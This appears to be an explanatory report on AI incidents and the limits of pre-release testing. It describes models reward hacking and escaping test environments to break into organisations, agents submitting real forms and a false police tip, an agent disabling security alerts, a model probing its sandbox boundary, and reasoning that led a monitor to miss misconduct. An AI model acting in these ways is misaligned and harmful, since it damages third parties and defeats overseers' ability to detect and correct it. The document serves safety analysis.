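Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded it on those tasks only for accepting failure. The second version's training left out those tasks and penalised needless clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable.

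Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have removed those tasks. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a wider range of them. The median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, was 2 for this copy and 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic made this comparison after the incidents, using scenarios designed with them in mind. Still, the developer's knowledge of the training raised the right concern about how the model behaves when it can't finish its task, even though the test scores showed no clear difference.

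Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, and the training record did not fully explain it. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in this training and in about 2% later, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently.

Reward hacking may matter too. Digital Trends reported OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into five organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of parts of that incident. None of its production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This supports the view that learning to cheat in training can lead to more serious misconduct, though it doesn't establish what caused the original incident.

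### Overreach in routine work

Other incidents began with much more ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The model submitted the real form when the copy failed to load or when it closed the copy by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

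In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Judging by the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. This is a rare condition in the sense used earlier, because a made-up form entry is at worst a nuisance on most web pages, and a small sample of pages would probably include none where it could mislead a murder investigation.

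OpenAI's agents have made comparable mistakes in the company's own work. OpenAI reported that when a user told one agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. OpenAI's fixed tests check whether agents get around explicit refusals or exceed their permissions. It is harder to anticipate when an agent will apply a harmless instruction too broadly, because there are so many such instructions and most misreadings do no damage. The failure seems to have been rare, but it was serious because the agent could change a safeguard. OpenAI's auditor agents have deliberately provoked similar overreach, which suggests that a search could find more such cases before they happen in use.

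### When a model changes its own inputs

Some of the text a deployed model produces returns to it as input through public posts, saved memories, shared code or the record of a long task. The comparison between test and deployment distributions has so far left out this feedback.

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and often called itself "MechaHitler". Grok could read posts on X, so its own replies and people's reactions to them could influence what it wrote next. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model that had made Grok echo users' posts, so the feedback may have amplified the behaviour without starting it. Either way, a test on the previous week's posts would not have included the posts that influenced Grok during the incident.

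A developer who tests separate conversations before release learns only how often bad outputs arise spontaneously, because outputs from one test never become inputs to another. Suppose that after release a bad output arises spontaneously in one conversation in a million, and that each bad output leads, on average, to r others by entering later inputs. If r is less than 1, the total rate settles at 1/(1 − r) per million, which is ten times the spontaneous rate when r is 0.9. If r is 1.5, a single bad output leads to about 58 in the tenth round, and the number keeps growing until someone intervenes or there are no more conversations to affect.

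Some safety researchers worry that a model might adopt a harmful aim only in rare circumstances, perhaps during an unusually ambitious task, and then pass it on to other copies through shared files or instructions. The model's clean record before release could still have been accurate at the time. These researchers think this is unlikely with current models, which are not reliable or stealthy enough, but they expect the risk to grow as developers give models longer memories and more access to one another's work.

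Milder forms of this feedback have already appeared. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. In the Mythos 5 incident, the feedback happened within a single run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Deployment simulation normally samples one reply after each prefix, so it would not show an instruction losing its effect over later turns.

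### What incident reports leave out

Published incidents prove that a failure is possible, but they rarely show how often it happens, because nobody has counted the occasions on which it could have happened. Even when someone has, the rate depends heavily on which occasions they count. In July, Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of its own hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Digital Trends. The institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer can't apply either figure to the coding assistant without knowing how often its customers create similar conditions.

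Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. That is plausible for the most extreme actions. But in simulated software engineering, data and system maintenance tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its sealed-off environment in about 60% of runs. The tasks could not be completed without crossing it, so the result's relevance to ordinary use again depends on how often real tasks have the same constraint.

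Many incidents probably go unnoticed. Two of the organisations affected by the hacking tests had not detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model had sent it on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

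Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents also missed the one involving Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The wider search also wasn't designed to find misconduct that leaves no sign of internet access.

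A model's own reasoning can also mislead the systems that look for misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Companies then choose what to publish. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of most organisations and some technical details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. A company with many published incidents may have worse models, or it may search more carefully and report more of what it finds. Outside scrutiny should help to separate these explanations. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's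 risk report, has agreed to investigate the hacking incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the US government announced in October that AI companies must notify affected parties, but a company can do this without making the incident public.

Safeguards also hide some of the evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company learns less about what the model would have done next. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its released products would have stopped all three of its main incidents early. Customers would have been safer, but nobody would have seen the many hours of misconduct that followed. If a developer adds strong safeguards and then records fewer incidents, the model's propensities may not have changed. To find out, the developer has to count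 blocked attempts as well as completed ones, and test the model without the safeguards in an environment that really is disconnected from the internet.
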